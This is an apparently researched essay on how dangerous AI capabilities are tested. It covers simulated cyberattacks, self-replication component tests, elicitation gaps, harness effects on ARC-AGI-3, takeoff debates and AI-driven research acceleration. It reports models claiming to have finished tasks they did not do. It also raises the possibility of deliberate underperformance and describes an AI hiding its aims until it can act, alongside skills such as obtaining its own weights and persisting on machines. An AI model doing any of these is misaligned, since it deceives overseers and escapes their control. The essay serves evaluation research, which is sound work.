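| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

Over eighteen months, the average at the smaller budget rose from under 2 steps to nearly 10. The best attempt in that period reached step 22. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. A test that recorded only complete attacks would have scored every model zero until then, so the early warning came from AISI's decision to count partial progress.

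In December 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Four months later, one model completed the whole simulation. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July.

The first published result also understated the capability of the model some users already had. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, there were two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one and a much stronger one from April. AISI's figure of 3 in 10 came from the weaker version, but participants in Project Glasswing, who had early access to the model, received the stronger one.

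This case is about as favourable to the premise as any could be. The precursor was an earlier part of the same attack, so it was clear in advance that a model had to get through the earlier stages before it could finish the simulation. It is much harder to establish that link between, say, answering biology questions and guiding a novice through laboratory work. The simulation also doesn't prove that a model must be able to complete this attack before it can seriously damage a real network by some other route.

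Success in the simulation is not enough to show that a model could carry out a real attack either. The network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders, partly because undefended networks may soon become so easy for models that the tests can't distinguish strong models from stronger ones.

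Partial scores can be hard to interpret too. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the scores alone whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for one step or could not follow a long plan. The difference matters for a forecast because better supporting software might help a model follow a long plan without teaching it anything new about computer security.

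On the other hand, these tests are cheap. One attempt with the full token budget cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. Much of the saving comes from not needing people to volunteer or defend the network, but their absence also limits what we can conclude from a pass.

### The component skills of self-replication

Barnes's team began to watch for self-replication in 2023. AISI later divided the threat into parts instead of building one long attack. To replicate, a model would have to obtain its own weights, get money or computing power, install itself on new machines and keep its access to them. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, has 20 groups of tests for these skills.

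According to AISI, models that cannot do every component task probably cannot replicate on their own, but being able to do every one would not show that they could combine the tasks.

The best of the seven models tested was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models did well at renting computing power. They failed completely at a stand-in for the identity checks that financial services use, and AISI took this as a sign that they would have trouble getting access to ordinary banking without human help.

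That qualification weakens the reassurance, because a model with a human accomplice may not need to pass an identity check. An accomplice could make other component skills unnecessary too. AISI accordingly limited its inference from failure to the account of replication that its researchers had drawn up.

Models improved quickly on these tests. On 11 of the 20 groups, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

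AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. The tests are simplified and simulate many outside services. A real attempt would require a model to carry out several actions in sequence without anyone noticing.

Some failures may also have had little to do with ability. In AISI's 2025 tests, models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. A low score, even on a well-chosen test, may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

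## Drawing out what a model can do

A model that fails a task in a test might have succeeded with better elicitation, so test results set only a lower limit on what the model can do. A policy that depends on these results needs an upper limit, because a developer that goes without a safeguard is relying on the model being unable to do something dangerous.

### Testers against attackers

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that more thorough testing with current methods cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out all of a model's abilities. A model with most of the skills for a dangerous task may also learn the missing one from its prompt. Even the lower limit that tests establish applies only to similar tasks. A model that answers 60 percent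 of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but carrying out a real attack is a different kind of task.

To assess the risk of misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, and likely against amateurs. Testers lose much of their advantage if the model's weights leak. Against a state, they cannot be sure how good the attackers' methods are, because governments keep their best methods secret. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it "extremely likely" that the tests of 2024 overlooked important threats or failed to draw out what models could do.

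They are less worried about sophisticated attackers while models are no better than people, because a skilled attacker may find it easier to do the work alone than to coax it out of a model. That changes once a model can do the work cheaply on a large scale.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines the assumptions under which elicitation can set an upper limit on risk, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Treating it as an empirical question is probably more useful for a developer, who can act without proof. If elicitation gaps are usually small, or at least predictable, the developer can allow for them.

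### Gaps measured up to 2024

Besides changing a finished model's prompt, tools or training, people can organise its work with surrounding software, or let it try many times and pick the best answer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the benefits of such improvements on a common scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain:

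$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the model, and $C'$ is the computing power needed to train a model that matches the improved model's score without the improvement.

Toolformer, for example, was a small language model that researchers trained further to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. The improvement was therefore equivalent to increasing Toolformer's training compute more than 20-fold. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase on one language benchmark and less on others. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to a more than 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were equivalent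 to more than a 5-fold increase, and those that required further training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

A single change to a prompt could improve a model's performance more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered new tests under Anthropic's first policy, at least on the tasks where the change helped.

These factors are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to pick favorable benchmarks. In the step-by-step comparison, the larger model had received too little training for its size, which inflated the gain. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from combining several improvements on the same task.

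METR (2024) measured the gap on 195 tasks, mostly in programming, research and reasoning. GPT-4 completed 5 percent of them after only its initial training. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, completed 30 percent with the same simple software around it. To improve on this, METR added tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38 percent, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

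This result is encouraging for moderates, because it suggests that once a developer has trained a model competently, outsiders will struggle to get much more out of it. METR called the evidence inconclusive, partly because it had limited means of training the model further. It also warned that dangerous abilities might have more room for improvement than ordinary ones, since OpenAI had put less work into them.

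A computer security test from the same period supports the warning. According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, which are common programming errors that let an attacker write to memory that should be off limits. After a project called Naptime gave it better surrounding software, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

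Further training may draw out abilities that prompting misses. *The Elicitation Game* compared ways of drawing out abilities that researchers had hidden in models. Further training worked best, and putting examples in the prompt worked moderately well. Someone who steals a model's weights can train it however they like, so testers who only write prompts may underestimate what the thief could do with it.

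### The computing budget for each attempt

METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but newer models can benefit from far more. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8 percent of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI suggested that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

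AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the best models on AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the 80 percent horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. The sevenfold difference is about 2.8 doublings, so at that rate testers who used the small budget would be about 13 months behind someone who used the large one, which is more than a safety buffer of one year's progress would cover.

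The gap also tends to widen with newer models, because they gain more from a larger budget than older ones do. A developer that measured a small gap on its last model could therefore allow for too small a gap on the next.

AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones closest to a serious real attack. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

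AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million-token cap when it tracks time horizons. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. The cap lets AISI compare one model with the next, but a developer should not use the capped figure to decide whether a model is safe.

Larger budgets do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. It may therefore help less with advice on biological weapons, where checking requires a slow laboratory experiment.

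### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On one day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score reflects how efficiently the model plays compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

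ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores used different levels of reasoning effort, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of the harness. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 at high. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at max.

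If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, and a policy required safeguards at 80 percent, testers with the Standard harness would have concluded that Astra was at least 17 points short, whatever the reasoning effort. Testers with the Provider Adapter harness would have found it well over the threshold every time. The first group would have let the developer go ahead without the safeguards, and could not have spotted the mistake from its own results.

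The higher score also cost less to reach, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. An attacker could have spent less than the testers and got more out of the model.

ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so the comparison is fair. The Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. People making safety decisions need the Provider Adapter score, because customers can use those features.

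OpenAI had found the problem in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports, based on records of play, that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the finding.

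People outside the developer can also find such improvements. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. Strands Agents was promoting its own software, so the claim needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, an outside team raised the score of a model already available to customers by almost 70 percentage points.

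Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

### How to look harder

In its March guidelines, METR (2024) recommends that testers improve their prompts, tools and training on one set of tasks and take the final score on another. It advises them to first make sure the model follows instructions and uses its tools properly, then sort its remaining failures by cause.

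A "spurious" failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds, which a little more training would probably change. Testers should fix the fault and run the task again, or count the attempt as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Testers should try to overcome real failures on the practice tasks but still count them as failures in the final score. METR treats some failures as trade-offs because the fix helps with one task and hurts with another. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, while one that never checks makes more mistakes.

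By this standard, the discarded reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 looks like a spurious failure. It made a large difference to the score, it was easy to fix, and OpenAI uses the fix across its products. Someone could have found it by reading the records of play, as METR asks testers to do for every final attempt that falls short of the best possible result.

Testers should end by stating that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to raise it. METR described these rules as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them for a full evaluation.

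AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, turns similar advice into a checklist. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, work through the known prompting techniques and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. They also consider which attacker to match, which makes the task of outdoing attackers more definite. Attackers differ in their skill with models, knowledge of the subject and computing power, so a test that covers what a lone amateur could do may provide little evidence of what a state laboratory could do.

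AISI has since begun testing models at several token budgets to find the point where more tokens no longer help. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. In AISI's April 2026 tests on simulated networks, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A score that levels off is better evidence of an upper limit, but only for the harness used in the test, because a better harness might let the model use the extra tokens. A model might also underperform on purpose.

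### Covering the gap with a buffer

To choose a large enough safety buffer, a developer must estimate the elicitation gap without knowing the model's full ability.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how an estimate based on the previous model can go wrong. Suppose again that danger begins at 80 percent and that testers have only the Standard harness. In OpenAI's July experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, on a different set of games, the gap was 25 points, so a buffer of that size would set the alarm at 55 percent. Astra would have triggered it at the two highest levels of effort, with 62.7 and 59.3 percent, but just missed it at the third-highest, with 54.8 percent, where the gap was actually 45 points.

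Developers can also build in a buffer by making the test easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model reached a threshold by passing half the tasks, with the one-in-ten rule applied to each task.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company has since replaced, required a full assessment of a model that had gained the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests, or had accumulated six months of improvements in further training and elicitation. Anthropic counted months because it had no better way to measure those improvements. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

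That default is sensible, because doubt leads to more protection. But the assessment only had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score until it changed two settings it already used in its products. If a developer can be surprised by the effect of its ordinary settings, it may also misjudge which advances would be surprising.

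Barnett and Thiergart raise another objection to buffers that depend on a precursor capability. A better elicitation method could reveal the precursor and the dangerous ability at the same time, even if the developer had assumed they were far apart.

### What zero successes can show

Even with perfect elicitation, a model that sometimes succeeds may fail every attempt in a test by chance. Let $p$ be the true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

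$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to $-3$. It is slightly too high for small $n$.

The last column of this table applies each rate to a million attempts, an assumed figure for a model with many users.

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the true rate | Expected successes in a million attempts at that rate |
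|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (3/n gives 30%) | About 259,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | About 3,000 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or zero, but the test has not shown that. Ten attempts, the number AISI reported for several of its network simulations, rule out very little. A model that succeeds one time in ten would meet the 10 percent standard in Anthropic's first policy, but it would fail all ten attempts about 35 percent of the time.

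Testers would need about three million attempts without a success to bring the upper limit down to one success in a million. AISI's cyber attempts cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million-token budget, so testing one task this way would cost around $30 million. A thousand attempts would cost about $10,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

Running more attempts reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. The attempts usually share a prompt, a harness and a token budget, so a fault in any of these can make them all fail. Repeating the test with the Standard harness, however many times, would not have revealed what Astra could do with its reasoning preserved.

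The remaining uncertainty matters more when an attacker can try many times. If the true success rate is at the upper limit, someone who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker trying to break into computers can automate attempts, run them cheaply and quickly see which ones worked, so a success rate of 0.3 percent could be enough. That rate would be close to useless to someone trying to make a biological weapon, because each attempt takes materials and months of work and risks attracting attention.

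## Whether dangerous abilities grow gradually

A developer that clears one model and starts training the next is relying on abilities growing gradually enough for testers to notice them before they reach a dangerous level. If abilities jump, the first model to show a warning sign may already be past that level.

Gradual growth can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous. The essay reviews a forecast by Tom Davidson, who expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects clearly superhuman AI within another year. Although this growth is gradual, a developer that tested every six months would test only about six times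 during those three years.

Testers see only one score for each model they test, so a steep enough rise in ability looks the same to them as a jump. The premise therefore depends on how much abilities grow between one test and the next.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

Years before the first evaluation-triggered policies, researchers were arguing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from being useful to being far more capable than people. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defended what he called a slow takeoff, in which the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At growth of 3 to 4 percent a year, doubling takes about two decades, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than ordinary growth.

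In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and a leading pessimist, went through the essay point by point. He and Christiano then argued about it in an online chat.

Christiano argues that people build a slightly worse version of a technology before they build the good one. A slightly worse version of an AI that could take over the world would still be worth a fortune, so somebody would have paid for it earlier. If a company can raise a certain sum to train the AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months before to train one that could only transform it. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If a system could improve itself out of control in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done so before the faster one existed.

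Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors but doubted that they would do much. The first nuclear reactor was already nearly critical an hour before it went critical, but it was producing little power.

Whether a reactor's chain reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. After $n$ rounds, one neutron has become $k^n$ on average. Ten thousand rounds therefore leave about 0.00005 neutrons if $k = 0.999$, but about 22,000 if $k = 1.001$. Yudkowsky thought that AI systems working on their own improvement could cross a threshold like the one at $k = 1$ after a very small change. Physicists can tell that a reactor is nearing its threshold by measuring $k$, which climbs from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 while the power output stays low. For AI, the closest equivalent to $k$ is how much today's models speed up the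 work of building better ones.

His other main example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He reckoned that chimps have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10 percent of the human impact on the world. A few genetic changes apparently produced an animal that could learn metallurgy, although evolution had never selected for that ability. Christiano had argued that this leap happened because evolution wasn't selecting chimps for usefulness. AI developers want every model to be useful, so he expected usefulness to increase gradually. Yudkowsky thought this showed only that AI might go differently, and that the human case still proves a small change in design can produce a much more general mind.

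They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go with only a little new technology. Christiano attributed the break to money, because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He expected companies to spend so much on advanced AI that nobody could pull ahead like that again. Yudkowsky answered that breakthroughs often happen away from where the money is going, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

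Much of the exchange concerned the economy, which testers don't measure. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep many uses of AI off the market until it was too late. That is a good reason not to rely on growth statistics for a warning, but testers can measure an AI's abilities in a laboratory without a regulator's approval. His point about concealment is harder for testers to address. He argued that an AI that could hide 95 percent of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything would act. Its behaviour would therefore change suddenly even though its ability to hide had grown smoothly.

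Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet and failed to find one. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would improve steadily and would greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if they stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little in advance can't claim afterwards to have been right. The complaint is fair, but because Yudkowsky never ruled out steady progress, the steady progress since 2021 is only weak evidence against him.

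Christiano wasn't certain of a slow takeoff either. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, someone who appears to be Christiano raised the figure from 30 percent to 40–50 percent.

In the comment's simple model, AI output adds to human output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the total is 2 when AI output reaches 1 and 1 + 3 = 4 a year later, the first doubling within a single year. Four years before AI output reached 1, it was 1/81, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. That is almost a doubling, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grows faster, the takeoff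 is fast by Christiano's definition, even though output in the model grows without any sudden jump.

### The argument over emergent abilities

In 2022, researchers began to find what looked like sudden jumps in the abilities of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing up to a certain size and then did much better. *Emergence* (2025) cites a list of 137 emergent abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a 2022 paper by another group, which found that performance was predictable in general but could rise abruptly on a particular task.

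Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. Under exact-match scoring, if a model gets one digit wrong in the answer to a long sum, it scores zero, the same as for gibberish. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, if researchers instead measure the probability that a model assigns to each correct token, the improvement is smooth and predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics".

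This meant that testers could hope to get an early warning by choosing a score that gives partial credit. But the danger itself may still grow abruptly. A recipe for a nerve agent with one wrong step may be useless, so exact match can be the better measure of harm even when it is the worse measure of progress.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token, both during training and from one model size to the next. Over the same range, the model's overall prediction error falls smoothly. One hypothesis that would explain both is that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and the small jumps add up to a smooth curve.

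If that is right, a dangerous ability that draws a little on many skills should grow smoothly, while one that needs every skill on a list will appear only when the model gains the last one. In the 2026 study, researchers also altered a few attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another, and brought out abilities before they appeared on their own. This might give testers an early warning, though a complicated dangerous ability may depend on much more than a few attention heads.

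### A task with twenty steps

A simple calculation shows how smooth progress can look like a jump. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps, a model must get all of them right, and it succeeds at each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

$$P = p^{20}$$

The last column of the table gives the average number of steps a model completes before its first failure, counted as 20 if it never fails.

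| Success on each step | Success on the whole task | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 82% | 18.0 |

A tester who counts only completed tasks will probably miss the first model's ability, because there is an 89 percent chance that all ten attempts fail. Scoring each step shows that the model already gets four in five right, and lets the tester calculate how often it would complete the task if it got more of them right. AISI got its early warning in the simulated attack on a company network the same way, by giving partial credit.

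However, single-step scores become misleading near 100 percent. A rise from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the chance of completing the task, even though it looks like a small gain on a test that models have nearly mastered. Testers should therefore use step scores to estimate success on the whole task, then compare that estimate with a threshold.

Success on the whole task can also rise surprisingly fast. If the failure rate on each step starts at 20 percent and halves every four months, after a year it is 2.5 percent, and the success rate for the whole task has gone from 1 percent to 60 percent.

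Real steps are not independent. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and one very hard step can block a model that does well on all the others. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the individual steps. An estimate based on isolated steps will then overstate the model's ability, which is the safer error. But if a later model learns to keep track of a long task, its score on the whole task can rise sharply while its scores on the individual steps barely change.

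### Trends and jumps from 2024 to 2026

Broad measures of AI capability have risen fairly steadily. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The best model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch's own estimates of the recent trend are 14 and 15 points a year. But according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Extending the old trend from that month would have predicted roughly half the progress that followed.

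METR's time horizons have also grown faster recently. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every seven months. In METR's January 2026 table, which METR later corrected slightly, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's work in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and puts GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about a working week.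 That doubling time is a little longer than 89 days, so these figures show no further speeding up in 2026. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks.

Scores on single tests have risen much more suddenly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score under the Standard harness rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in early September. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable. AISI reported in May 2026 that the newest models had exceeded the trend AISI had found on cyber tasks.

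The rise on ARC-AGI-3 looks less like a jump if we include Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 percent in July, and convert the scores into odds. A score of 0.5 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 199. By July the odds were about 86 times better, having roughly tripled every month for four months. From July to September they improved by a factor of 3.9 in about six weeks, which is only slightly slower. On a logarithmic scale, the odds for the three best scores lie almost on a straight line. A developer that tested every six months could still have seen only the first and last scores.

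Changing the scale can make a jump in ability disappear, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has the right scale. No unit of AI ability always represents the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, so a small step in a score may reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, the question of whether AI progress is really smooth has no clear answer. Testers can still measure how many months passed between the first visible sign and the dangerous ability, because months have a fixed length.

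Single tests matter more than the index for that question, because a policy sets thresholds for particular abilities. A broad index averages out jumps in those abilities. It can help a developer predict roughly how capable next year's models will be overall, but it won't show which month a model will learn to break into a well-defended network.

### When AI speeds up AI research

People did most of the research behind these trends. If AI models take over a large share of it, better models will speed up the research that produces their successors, and the growth rate will rise. This is the most likely cause of a break in the trends. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions some economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

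Christiano described the process in his 2021 chat with Yudkowsky. AI makes the whole field twice as fast, then perhaps twice as fast again six months later, then again after another three months. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

and the field would double its speed without limit in a single year. Something would run out first, perhaps chips or the patience to wait for slow experiments. But a developer could be in serious trouble well before that, without any one step being a jump.

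Anthropic may have reached the first doubling. METR staff worked inside the company from August to October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and thought the pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the figure was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

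This result is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the redacted details could have helped other companies go faster.

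Most outsiders could not have seen the acceleration coming. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. The difference matters for a safety buffer because a single step uses up part of the buffer once, while a faster pace shortens every later warning.

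Anthropic had been more cautious than METR. Its public report in August described a considerable speedup from AI, but less than a doubling of the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

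Such small differences matter because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading of the November assessment, that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a weak staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Experts disagreed about when the thresholds had been crossed even though the growth was gradual and observable.

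The case against a coming explosion rests mostly on the difference between tests and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do on the job. He uses OpenAI's data on its own research, in which the length of task that models completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Anthropic's staff also still use models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

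In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share $f$ of the research by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest alone. The overall speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $s = 12$, the company doubles its speed when $f$ is about 55 percent. Making AI faster at the same work then adds very little, because even an infinitely fast AI would raise the overall speedup only from 2 to 2.2. The company can get much faster only if AI takes over work that people still do.

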